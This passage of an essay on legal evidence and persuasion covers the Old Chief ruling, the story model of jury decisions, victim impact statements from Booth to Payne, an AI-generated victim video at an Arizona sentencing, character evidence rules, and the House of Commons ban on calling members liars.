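O'Connor's argument was stronger when she used Souter's own point about gaps against him. If jurors hear only that the defendant is a felon, they may wonder what he did and why nobody will tell them, and they might imagine something worse than the truth. The defendant also chooses whether to withhold the details, and one whose felony was minor would probably want the jury to know. A shrewd juror could therefore take an admission without details as a sign that the crime was serious. Souter replied that leaving out the earlier crime leaves no gap in the story of the later one. That answers the worry that jurors will be confused, but they may still wonder what the earlier crime was.

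She also thought that a limiting instruction could deal with any harm, and that the one in this case had done so. The trial judge had told the jurors to use the conviction only to assess Old Chief's believability, not as evidence of guilt, but Old Chief had never testified. Jurors who followed the instruction literally would have had to acquit him of being a felon with a gun, since they could not have used the only evidence that he was a felon. They convicted him, so the case is weak evidence that jurors follow limiting instructions.

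Justice O'Connor objected on constitutional grounds that the government must prove every element of a crime to the jury, and that a defendant can't remove one by conceding it. But under the majority's rule, the jury still decides whether the defendant is a felon, based on his own admission, which is good evidence.

### The same evidence in two orders

Souter's account of how jurors think resembles a psychological theory called the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s. According to the model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why, rather than adding it up item by item. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that fits the story best.

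In one of their studies, Pennington and Hastie showed people called for jury duty a film of a re-enacted murder trial and asked them to explain their verdicts. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska reports that 45% of the events they mentioned had never come up in court. Some of these additions are unavoidable, because witnesses can rarely testify to what a defendant was thinking. But the finding suggests that when a court leaves something out, jurors may supply their own version.

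The interviews could not show that stories cause verdicts, since people might pick a verdict first and invent a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, therefore varied how easy each side's story was to build. They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The summary contained 50 prosecution statements, followed by 50 defence statements. For each side, some students heard the statements in story order, as the events had happened, and others heard them in witness order, as witnesses had given them at the original trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

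| Share choosing "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same 100 statements, yet the share voting guilty ranged from 31% to 78%. Each side did better when it alone used story order. When both sides used the same order, the advantage largely disappeared. The guilty shares were then 59% and 63%, a difference of about one person in groups of roughly 32.

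An opening statement can have a similar effect. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it prepared them for the defence's.

### Distortion or understanding

Chronological order might help jurors understand the evidence. The order of witnesses depends on who saw what and when they can testify, so a juror may hear about a stabbing on Monday and not hear about the threat that provoked it until Thursday. A juror who never connects the two misses part of what the evidence proves. If chronological order does help in this way, the students who heard the evidence in witness order misjudged it, and those who heard it in story order gave it its proper weight.

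One of Pennington and Hastie's own results counts against a purely favourable reading. Hearing both sides in story order made students more confident in their verdicts, whichever verdict they chose, but did not bring them much closer to agreement. They split 59% to 41%, so at least 41% of them were wrong.

In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, the psychologists Hastie and Pennington concluded that a consistent and plausible story sways jurors too much, and that jurors pay too little attention to whether the witnesses are credible and whether each inference holds. They advised trial judges to stress both points in their instructions.

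Griffin illustrates how this might happen with the 2008 Wisconsin trial of Mark Jensen for poisoning his wife Julie. She had left a letter with a neighbour naming her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution described a frightened woman in an abusive marriage. The defence described a depressed woman who had learned of her husband's affair, killed herself and framed him. The letter is consistent with both stories, but one juror called it a "clear road map" to conviction. Griffin worries that a familiar plot can override doubts better supported by the evidence. She thinks banning stories would be unworkable, and would instead have judges warn jurors about such risks before they hear prejudicial evidence and explain why the law excludes some of it.

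The order experiment can't settle the matter because nobody established which verdict was correct. A better test would use cases with known answers, like the detective stories in the AI debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, and count how often people reached the right answer with each order. It would also need more emotional material, because Hastie and Pennington studied typical criminal cases rather than extremely violent or racially charged ones. We can therefore infer little from their results about how a story affects jurors when it also makes them angry.

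For now, the fairest policy is probably to let both sides tell their stories. Either side can put its evidence in chronological order, so the order itself isn't evidence, and its effect on verdicts seems to cancel out when both sides do it. A rule that broke up only one side's story would give the other an advantage. Replacing jurors with professionals would not remove the problem. Koehlert-Page cites a study in which Kenneth Chestek sent judges two sets of written arguments, and the judges overwhelmingly found the set that told a story more persuasive.

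### When a neutral statement is enough

Old Chief's admission worked because the jurors only had to decide whether he had a qualifying conviction, and nothing about Fenner's injuries could affect that. A bare statement is a good substitute for evidence of any fact of this kind, such as the date of a contract or the identity of a body, provided that the evidence has no other legitimate use in the case.

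A neutral statement is a poor substitute for the details when a judge has to decide how bad an act was. Suppose Old Chief had returned to court for sentencing, and the judge was required to consider the seriousness of his earlier crime. The statement that he had once committed a felony would be useless, since felonies range from possessing undersized lobsters to murder. Even the official record, which described the harm he caused as "serious bodily injury", would not help much, because that could mean a broken jaw or permanent paralysis.

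The judge in this example mostly lacks detail, and plain language can supply much of it. A report could state that Fenner had three broken ribs and spent a month in hospital (details invented here) without a photograph or a tearful witness. A neutral rewriting that kept such details would lose much less than Old Chief's one-line admission. Souter's moral argument implies that it would still lose something, because he thought jurors needed a concrete account to grasp the "human significance" of a fact as well as its truth. If he was right, a judge who knew about every injury could still underestimate how serious the wrong was.

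## Admitting grief: victim impact statements

A sentencing judge could learn from a list of Fenner's injuries what happened to his body, but not what his life was like afterwards. Most American courts now let victims describe that themselves. A victim impact statement is an account, presented at sentencing, of how a crime affected the victim or, after a killing, the victim's family. It may be a written report, a speech in court or a video. Relatives of a murder victim usually describe what the victim was like and how the family has suffered since. Some also say what they think of the killer and what sentence they want.

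Victim impact statements are heard only after a conviction, so they can't cause a wrongful conviction, as a gruesome photograph might. But they can lengthen a sentence, and in a capital case, where jurors usually choose between prison and execution, they may lead to a death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court barred most of this evidence from capital sentencing in 1987, then reversed itself four years later.

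### From Booth to Payne

The first ruling, *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), arose from a 1983 robbery in which John Booth and Willie Reid stabbed Irvin Bronstein, 78, and his wife Rose, 75, to death in their Baltimore home. Maryland law required a report on the effects of the crime, so a state official interviewed four of the couple's relatives. Their son had found the bodies at four in the afternoon, and he now woke at four every morning. Their daughter couldn't look at a kitchen knife without thinking of the murders. One granddaughter had married two days after the bodies were found and gone to the funeral instead of leaving on her honeymoon. The report mentioned more than a thousand sympathy cards and recorded the son's opinion that the killers had "butchered" his parents "like animals".

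Booth's lawyer tried to keep the report out. When that failed, he asked the prosecutor to read it aloud instead of calling the relatives, because he thought live witnesses would inflame the jurors more. The prosecutor agreed, so the jurors heard about the family's grief in an official's words. They sentenced Booth to death for killing Mr Bronstein and to life in prison for killing Mrs Bronstein. The report described the loss of both parents, so it can't by itself explain why the sentences differed.

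The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence by five votes to four. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that jurors in a capital case must concentrate on the defendant and the crime. A killer often knows nothing about his victim's family, so their suffering may have no bearing on how blameworthy he is. Powell also feared that a death sentence could depend on how well the relatives spoke or how much the community had valued the victim. A defendant could not easily answer such evidence either. He could hardly disprove a bereaved son's claim to be sleeping badly, and if he attacked the victim's character, the hearing might become a trial of the victim.

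Two years later, in *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), the Court extended the ban to prosecutors' speeches. Demetrius Gathers had murdered Richard Haynes, an unemployed man with a history of mental illness who called himself "Reverend Minister". Gathers and his companions had searched Haynes's bags for something to steal and scattered his papers on the ground. The prosecutor read the jury a long sporting prayer from one of these papers and held up Haynes's voter registration card as a sign that Haynes believed in his community. Justice Brennan pointed out that the attackers had searched the bags in the dark for no more than a minute, and that nothing suggested Gathers had read either document.

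The Court overruled both decisions in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). A jury had convicted Pervis Payne of stabbing Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter Lacie to death, and of trying to kill her three-year-old son Nicholas. At sentencing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist described him as a good son, kind to children and unusually polite in prison. The prosecutor asked Nicholas's grandmother how the murders had affected the boy. She replied that he cried for his mother and often asked her whether she missed Lacie. The jury sentenced Payne to death.

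Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, held that states may, but need not, let capital juries hear about the victim's character and the family's loss. A defendant can still object if the evidence makes the hearing fundamentally unfair, a safeguard the Court returned to in *Andrew v. White*. Justice Marshall complained in dissent that only "the personnel of this Court" had changed since 1987, not the law or the facts.

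### Is the family's loss part of the crime?

The majority's main argument was that courts have always punished people partly for the harm they do. In his *Booth* dissent, Justice Scalia had given the example of a bank robber who may face execution if he shoots a guard dead but not if his gun misfires, even though his choice is the same. Justice Stevens answered that legislatures draw such distinctions in advance, for all defendants. A jury that hears about a family's grief decides after the crime how much it should count, and the next jury may decide differently.

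Justice Souter tried to connect the harm with the killer's choice. He argued that every murderer knows his victim is a unique person who probably has people close to him, so the family's suffering is foreseeable even if the killer has never heard of them. Justice Stevens replied that if every murderer knows this, every juror does too, so no witness is needed to prove it.

Stevens's reply answers Souter's argument but not the one about harm. Jurors know that murdered people tend to leave families behind, but not that one victim had no living relatives, or that another's son wakes at four every morning. They can learn from a statement how much harm a killer did, but it usually adds little about how wicked his decision was. Whether the sentence should depend on the harm or the decision is a moral question, and people who disagree about it will disagree about whether the evidence has any probative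 value.

The other main argument was fairness. Defendants in capital cases may present almost any sympathetic fact about themselves, and Scalia thought that silencing the victim's family produced a debate "with one side muted". Stevens replied that the victim is not on trial. He argued that if a man who murdered a shop assistant offered evidence that she had been immoral, everyone would agree it was irrelevant, and that the same rule should apply to evidence that a victim was good.

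This argument depends on the one about harm. A defendant's childhood bears on how much he is to blame. Whether the jury should hear about the family's loss depends on whether that loss also bears on the proper sentence, and the defendant's decision to call four witnesses doesn't change whether it does.

### Eloquent families and valued victims

If two families suffer equally but one includes an actor who can move a courtroom to tears, a jury that responds to the actor's skill will treat the two killers differently for no good reason. Skill in acting, like skill in writing, has no evidential weight. In his *Booth* dissent, Justice White called this worry a "makeweight" because prosecutors and witnesses also differ in ability. This is a fair objection to banning statements merely because some are better than others. But a court can often reduce the difference easily by having an official read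 a plain account, as happened at Booth's sentencing.

The worry that jurors will value some victims more than others is harder to dismiss. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund argued in Chambers, Nabrit and colleagues' *Booth v. Maryland Brief of Amicus Curiae* that victim impact evidence encourages death sentences based on race and social class. Rehnquist answered that the evidence is meant to show each victim's uniqueness, not to rank victims by worth. He offered *Gathers* as an illustration, since most people would not have considered the victim, Haynes, an important contributor to society. It is a poor example for his purpose because the prosecutor had presented Haynes as devout and civic-minded, which would have been pointless if jurors cared equally about every victim.

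In *Victim Impact Evidence in Capital Cases* (1998), Edith Greene and colleagues varied how respectable murder victims appeared. When the victim seemed more respectable, mock jurors felt more compassion for the family, thought the murder more serious, and believed that the victim's survivors had suffered more. The last result suggests that jurors may rank victims by worth without realizing it, because they can mistake a judgement about character for one about harm.

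In *Payne*, the Supreme Court left in place *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the proper sentence, because no relative had given such opinions at Payne's hearing. Oklahoma's courts nevertheless treated the ban as overruled. At Shaun Bosse's trial for killing a woman and her two children, prosecutors asked three of the victims' relatives to recommend a sentence, and all three recommended death. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the Supreme Court set aside the judgment upholding his sentence and held that only it could overrule its own precedents. Justices Thomas and Alito added that the Court had not decided whether the ban was correct.

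A relative's demand for execution shows jurors how angry the relative is, but adds little to what they could learn about the harm from a description of it. The ban on such demands therefore excludes less information than a ban on all victim impact evidence would. But it has an awkward side effect, because courts have often used similar reasoning to stop relatives from asking the jury for mercy.

### What the experiments measured

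Several experiments suggest that victim impact statements can make mock jurors more likely to choose a death sentence. In *Victim Impact Evidence in a Capital Trial* (1995), James Luginbuhl and Michael Burkhead asked people to sentence a convicted murderer and gave only some of them a victim impact statement. About 51% of those who received the statement chose death, compared with 20% of those who did not.

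Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise used more realistic material in *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale* (2011). They showed people eligible to serve on a capital jury video from a real sentencing hearing, and randomly assigned who saw the victim impact testimony. Those who saw it felt more anger, vengefulness and sympathy for the victim, and thought better of the victim's family and worse of the offender. The testimony also made them more inclined to impose a death sentence. Sympathy and empathy for the victim's side explained part of this effect.

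Neither experiment shows whether people responded to the facts or to how the facts were presented. A grieving witness cries while telling jurors what happened to a family, so removing the witness removes both the facts and the crying.

In *Victim Impact Testimony and Juror Judgments* (2002), Bryan Myers and colleagues independently varied how severe the harm was and how emotional the witness appeared. Mock jurors judged the offender more harshly when the harm was worse, but the witness's demeanour made little difference. If that result holds generally, Booth's lawyer gained little by keeping the family off the witness stand, and rewriting a victim impact statement in neutral language without changing the facts would preserve most of its effect on the sentence.

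In a later experiment, however, *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements* (2017), Narina Nuñez and colleagues found that an angry statement made mock jurors more likely to choose a death sentence, while a sad one did not. The change tracked the jurors' own anger, so emotional delivery may matter mainly when it makes jurors angry at someone. Content is also hard to keep constant in such a comparison, because an angry widow tends to talk about the killer and a sad one about her husband.

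Evidence from real courts points to smaller effects. *The Effects of Victim Impact Statements on Sentencing Decisions* (1994), by Robert Davis and Barbara Smith, reports a field experiment in the Bronx with 293 victims of crimes such as robbery and assault. Staff interviewed a randomly assigned group of the victims and gave court officials written impact statements, while officials received no statements for the other victims. The statements had no detectable effect on sentences.

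For *Victim Characteristics and Victim Impact Evidence in South Carolina Capital Cases* (2003), Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells interviewed former capital jurors in South Carolina. Jurors who had heard victim impact evidence tended to admire the victim more, but the researchers found no significant link between the evidence and the sentence.

These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments with mock jurors. The Bronx officials were professionals who regularly handled ordinary crimes, and a written form is easy to ignore. In South Carolina, prosecutors decided when to use the evidence, and they may have used it less when the crime was horrifying enough without it. Justice O'Connor made a similar point about Payne's jury, which had watched a video of the bodies before the grandmother spoke. She doubted that a few sentences about a crying child could inflame the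 jurors further.

The mock jury results show that victim impact statements can change sentences, and give some reason to think that much of the effect comes from the facts in the statements. They can't show whether the changed sentences were worse. If harm should count in sentencing, jurors who punish greater harm more severely are doing what the majority in *Payne* wanted.

### When empathy for one side shuts out the other

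Susan Bandes, a law professor, made an influential case against victim impact statements in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). She thought that jurors can't decide whether a person deserves to die without feeling something, and that the legal question should be which feelings a given story provokes and whether they help jurors decide.

Bandes reasoned that people empathize most easily with those who resemble them. Jurors can imagine being the Bronsteins' son, but few can imagine being John Booth, who killed the elderly couple while looking for money to buy heroin. To understand him, they would have to listen patiently to a story about a life unlike their own, and she thought a family's grief could make them unwilling to do so. Grief easily turns into anger at whoever caused it, and people who are angry with a man don't look for reasons to spare him. On this view, the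 family's testimony strengthens the prosecution's case and also makes jurors give less weight to the defense.

Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, replied in *In Defense of Victim Impact Statements* (2009) that judges and juries need to know what a crime did, and that the victim is often the best person to tell them. If judges or jurors feel angry on learning the truth, their anger may be an appropriate response to the crime. He also argued that statements can help victims recover and can make offenders face what they have done. A court could provide most of these benefits by letting the family speak after the jury has chosen the sentence.

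Another reply is that if empathy for one person can block empathy for another, as Bandes argues, the defendant's story might also block empathy for the victim. Jurors spend weeks in the same room as the defendant and may hear for days about his childhood, but they see the person he killed only in photographs of the body. O'Connor described such a victim as a "faceless stranger" in her *Gathers* dissent.

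An experiment could test Bandes's claim by varying whether jurors hear a sympathetic account of the defendant's childhood and whether they hear from the victim's family. Suppose, with invented figures, that the account lowers the share of jurors choosing death from 60% to 40% when the family doesn't speak. If grief merely adds 15 points, the account should lower the share from 75% to 55% when the family does. If grief prevents jurors from taking in the defendant's story, the share might fall only from 75% to 70%. Paternoster and Deise found that the testimony made people think worse of the offender. This fits Bandes's account, but people might also have thought worse of him simply because they learned how much damage he did.

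### The likeness of Christopher Pelkey

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, during a road rage confrontation. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing on 1 May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The court then watched an AI-generated video in which Pelkey appeared to speak.

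Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She had struggled with her own statement, and told NPR that she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), it told Horcasitas that he and Pelkey could probably have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. Horcasitas's lawyer didn't object at the time, but KVIA reported that he later said nobody had warned the defence about the use of AI.

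The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI, thank you for that," in remarks quoted by Good Morning America. He said he had heard the forgiveness and felt it was genuine. A longer extract in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) shows he also knew he was hearing the relatives' version of Pelkey. He told them that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it".

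Lang then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available to him. The prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). It is hard to tell how the video influenced him. Its message of forgiveness might have made him more lenient, or it might have made Pelkey's death seem a greater loss. The total sentence doesn't settle the question. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* notes that Lang let the two terms run at the same time. The prosecutors had asked for consecutive terms, so Horcasitas would serve less time than they wanted.

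On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike video carried undue emotional weight. The state and Pelkey's family replied that the video was clearly his sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). In an earlier case, *People v. Kelly* (2007), the California Supreme Court upheld a death sentence after jurors watched a twenty-minute film of a murdered teenager's life, narrated by her mother and set partly to music by Enya.

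On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, as Bontke (2026) reported in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. The three judges objected to the video's invented speech, though not to its real footage of Pelkey. In their view, the speech erased the "interpretive distance" between what his family believed he would have said and what he actually thought. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges also held that no disclaimer could cure the figure's claim that the video was a true representation of Pelkey.

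This reasoning is mostly about reliability. Wales could have written a forgiving speech whether or not her brother would have forgiven his killer, so the figure's words add no evidence beyond her own belief about him. A judge who hears them in Pelkey's voice may take them as additional evidence from Pelkey. The court had some real evidence of Pelkey's views, since his brother had read aloud a statement Pelkey wrote while alive. That statement could have supported the same conclusion without a human or artificial actor.

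The judges had less support for their conclusion about the video's effect. They admitted that the record didn't show exactly how it had influenced the sentence, but held that it had played a role and made the hearing fundamentally unfair. Wales points out that Lang spoke for about half an hour. But Lang, who knew that the family had made the video, praised it warmly and relied on Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as if Pelkey had expressed it. That fits the experiments in which Wistrich and colleagues found that sympathy affected judges' rulings, and it suggests that a warning label would not have been enough.

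Challenges to ordinary statements face a further difficulty when the judge who imposed the sentence rules on them. He has to decide whether grief distorted his own decision, and he may be the person least able to notice if it did. In *State v. Mayo* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026), a man serving 25 years had complained that the victim evidence at his sentencing was "overly emotional and dramatic", and the judge who had sentenced him rejected the complaint.

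New rules on AI evidence may not help much with sentencing. In May 2025, KVIA reported that a federal judicial panel had advanced a draft rule on the reliability of AI-generated evidence. But the federal rules of evidence don't bind state courts and generally don't apply at sentencing even in federal courts. For now, the Arizona ruling is the more direct restriction.

By early October 2026 the court had not set a date for the new hearing, which will be before a new judge. Wales, who wrote the message of forgiveness, told reporters that she was prepared to read the same words herself.

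## Limiting personal attacks: character evidence and parliamentary language

Justice Powell feared that victim impact evidence would turn a sentencing hearing into a trial of the victim. American courts and the British House of Commons both have rules to keep arguments from turning into disputes about the people involved. Neither bans personal attacks completely, because a judge sometimes has only a person's word as evidence and must decide how far to trust it.

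### When an attack on the speaker is relevant

In the dispute about the river, a chemist tested the water and found it unsafe. The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished several forms of personal attack in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), and the factory's advocate could try three of them on her. An abusive attack targets her character, for example by saying that she cheated on her husband. A circumstantial attack alleges that her actions conflict with her words, for example that she swims in the river every Sunday. A bias attack alleges that she has a motive to call the water unsafe whether or not it is, for example that a developer who wants the factory's land is paying her.

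Walton did not think such attacks were always fallacies. He thought an attack on a person was relevant when the claim rested on that person's word. The chemist says that she filled her bottles below the factory's pipe and that bacteria grew in them. The judge wasn't there and has to trust her, so it matters that she took the developer's money. If she argues instead from figures that the factory itself published, the money makes no difference, because the judge can check the arithmetic without trusting her.

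Even a relevant attack on a witness should only weaken her testimony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge starts at 50% and a chemist then reports that the river is polluted. An honest chemist would report pollution 80% of the time if the river is polluted and 20% of the time if it is clean. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 and should raise the estimate to 80%. A chemist who would report pollution whatever she found provides no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 50%. If the judge thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of chemist, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, and the estimate should be 60%. The attack should never bring the estimate below 50%, because discrediting a witness is not evidence for the other side.

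The circumstantial form is harder to classify. The chemist's Sunday swims may mean that she doubts her own results, or only that she is reckless. Walton often discussed a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly call this hypocrisy, but the hypocrisy doesn't weaken the parent's reasons against smoking.

Abuse can also pass for a relevant attack. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of psychological research, describes abusive replies that resemble a fair challenge to an authority, although the person attacked never relied on any authority. If the chemist presents the factory's own figures and its advocate asks what a failed medical student would know about rivers, he seems to be testing her expertise, but she hasn't asked anyone to rely on it. To apply Walton's test, a court has to consider the basis of the original claim as well as the attack.

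### Character evidence in American trials

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of evidence of a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor can't use a man's violent character to prove that he started a fight. The usual reason, which Justice Jackson gave in 1948, is that jurors give such evidence too much weight.

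The same fact may still be admitted for a different purpose. In a robbery trial, proof that the defendant stole a car is admissible if the robbers drove that car, because it links him to the robbery without any inference about his character. A defendant may also present evidence of his own good character, and the prosecutor may then answer it.

The largest exception concerns witnesses. A witness asks jurors to believe her, so her truthfulness bears on every fact she reports. Rule 608 lets the other side call someone to testify that she has a reputation for lying, or that in his opinion she is a liar. That person may not testify about unrelated traits, such as her drinking. A lawyer may also ask her about particular acts that bear on truthfulness, such as lying on a job application. If she denies the lie, however, the lawyer generally can't introduce the application to prove her wrong. Otherwise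 the trial could get sidetracked by a dispute over the application.

Courts allow more latitude for evidence of bias. According to the official notes reprinted in Justia's *Rule 609*, the absolute bar on outside proof applies only when its sole purpose is to show a witness's character for truthfulness. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), a bank robbery case, a defence witness contradicted the government's main witness. The Supreme Court approved of letting jurors hear that the defence witness and the defendant belonged to a prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another. This gave jurors a reason to doubt his testimony in that particular trial, which a general reputation for lying would not necessarily do.

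Under these rules, the factory's advocate probably could not bring up the chemist's marriage. He could ask whether she had ever faked results and use bank records to prove the developer's payments. Walton would recommend a similar approach.

The law departs further from Walton in Rule 609, which lets lawyers attack a witness with her criminal convictions. *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the official text in U.S. Reports, requires courts to admit convictions for crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, against any witness. Convictions for other serious crimes are also admissible, but when the witness is the defendant, the trial judge must find that the conviction's probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on him. This test is stricter than the ordinary Rule 403 balance, which favours admission.

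If Johnny Lynn Old Chief had testified, the jurors might have heard about his earlier assault by this route, supposedly as evidence of whether he was telling the truth. It is hard to see how an assault bears on honesty. Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* attributes the practice to the "dubious logic" that a person who breaks the law has lied to society. The danger is greatest when the old crime resembles the new one, because jurors can then easily draw the inference that Rule 404 forbids.

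The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that many trial courts had misapplied the test and admitted convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Appeals rarely correct these mistakes because, under *Luce v. United States* (1984), a defendant who does not testify cannot challenge the ruling, even if he stayed silent to keep his record from the jury. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test, under which a conviction's probative value would have to substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect. Fourteen of the fifteen public comments strongly supported the change.

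The committee wanted to keep defendants from being frightened out of testifying. Allowing personal attacks can therefore also deprive the jury of information. Jurors might learn a little about a defendant's honesty from his record, but if he stays silent to avoid questions about it, they lose his whole account of what happened.

### Calling a minister a liar

Members of the House of Commons have restrained one another's language for centuries. *Are You Calling Me a Liar?* quotes a guide from the late 1500s that forbade "reviling or nipping wordes". The modern authority is *Erskine May*, a handbook of parliamentary procedure. A Speaker's ruling in Hansard (1973), the official record of debates, gives the handbook's four classes of forbidden expression: imputing false or hidden motives, misrepresenting another member's words or accusing him of misrepresentation, charging him with deliberate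 falsehood, and using insults likely to cause disorder. According to the UK Parliament's guidance, *Use of unparliamentary language*, there is no fixed list of banned words, and much depends on context.

The ban on accusations of lying does not apply to a substantive motion, which is a separate proposal about a member's conduct that the House debates and votes on. The Speaker explained in Hansard (1978) that the accused member then gets notice of the charge and a chance to answer it, which "ensures fair play on all sides".

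In Hansard's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, cited paragraph 21.24 of *Erskine May* and reminded members that they could accuse one another of lying only on a substantive motion. He said the rule keeps members focused on the matters under discussion. Hoyle spoke before Prime Minister Keir Starmer made a statement on 20 April 2026 about Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had appointed ambassador to the United States. Officials had granted Mandelson security clearance in January 2025, although the government's vetting service had recommended refusing it. Starmer said nobody had told him this until 14 April 2026.

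Lee Anderson, of Reform UK, asked Starmer whether he agreed he had been lying. Hoyle told Anderson to withdraw the word and ordered him to leave when he refused. Zarah Sultana, of Your Party, called Starmer a "bare-faced liar", as Lynch, Taylor and Llewelyn (2026) reported in *Two MPs Ejected From Commons For Accusing Keir Starmer Of ‘Lying’*. She would not leave when asked, so the House suspended her.

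Other members attacked Starmer severely without breaking the rule. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, accused him of a catastrophic error of judgement and told him to resign. John Lamont, a Conservative, asked whether Starmer accepted that he had "inadvertently misled" the House (quoted in Lewis, 2026, *Point of Order*). Members can sometimes also get round the ban by quoting other people's views, which may be in order under a ruling in Hansard (2021).

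The House of Commons and American courts have nearly opposite rules about attacking a person's honesty. In court, truthfulness is the one part of a witness's character that the other side may readily attack, whereas members of the Commons may call a minister incompetent during any debate but must leave accusations of dishonesty for a separate one. Part of the reason is practical, since jurors have to decide whether to believe a witness before they can give a verdict, while the House can hold a second debate. Both institutions are also trying to keep a dispute about a person from displacing the main dispute, which courts do by limiting how lawyers may prove that a witness is a liar.

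Postponing the question works less well when the main dispute depends on the speaker's word, as this one partly did. Starmer was describing what he had known and when, so by Walton's test his honesty was relevant. Lamont's wording let members say that a statement was false but not that Starmer knew it was false. That difference matters because a lie about one meeting would give members more reason to doubt his other answers than an honest mistake would.

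Eight days later, Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, proposed in a substantive motion that the Committee of Privileges investigate whether Starmer had misled the House. In Beyond the Vote's *Referral of Prime Minister to Committee of Privileges* (2026), Hoyle tells members that they may question the truth of the particular answers named in the motion, but not Starmer's truthfulness in general. This restriction resembles Rule 404 because it kept his general character out of the debate.

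The House rejected the motion by 335 votes to 223, according to *Why I would refer the Prime Minister to the Privileges Committee* (Evans, 2026). Badenoch complained that the government had instructed its MPs to oppose it. Members were deciding only whether to investigate, so the vote doesn't show whether Starmer told the truth. But it does show that a minister whose party has a majority can avoid an investigation if the party stays loyal, which is a weakness of the procedure.

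The ban applies even to true accusations, as an earlier case shows. In January 2022 Hoyle ordered Ian Blackford, who led the Scottish National Party's MPs, out of the chamber for saying that Boris Johnson had wilfully misled Parliament about parties in Downing Street during the pandemic. In June 2023 the Committee of Privileges concluded that Johnson had deliberately misled the House. By then he was no longer prime minister and had just given up his seat. A ban this broad will sometimes protect a dishonest speaker during the months when his dishonesty matters most.

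The loss is smaller than it appears, because any opponent can call any minister a liar, guilty or innocent, so the word alone is almost no evidence. Listeners should be persuaded by evidence, such as a document that the minister had read and later denied seeing, and members may put that to him in ordinary debate. Anderson's question included no such evidence. The Spectator Australia's *Lee Anderson and Zarah Sultana are two sides of the same coin* (2026) pointed out that because he and Sultana used forbidden language, Starmer did not have to answer them.

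### How attacks on scientists change belief

Judges and Speakers have mostly relied on experience to decide which attacks to restrict. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of several kinds of attack in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They asked 439 American students to rate unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

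Each student read twelve such claims, mixed with twelve others that helped disguise the purpose of the study. Six of the twelve stood alone, and the other six each came with one sentence of criticism, one for each of the six kinds. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), after being told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then compared the ratings with those from students who had seen the same claim without criticism. They later repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

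| Criticism, as applied to Dr Martinez | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His university had very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

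In both groups, the first four criticisms reduced support by similar amounts, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The last two had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected criticism of the data to reduce support more than a purely personal attack, but it did not. The second experiment was a replication, but the same team ran it with the same claims.

Nobody knows the right rating for a claim about foot powder, but one comparison suggests a mistake. If Martinez fabricated the data in this study, it is no evidence for his claim, whereas the study might still be genuine if he fabricated data in an earlier paper. The earlier offence should therefore reduce support for the claim by less, but in both groups it reduced support by at least as much. People give either too much weight to past misconduct or too little to fraud in the study itself.

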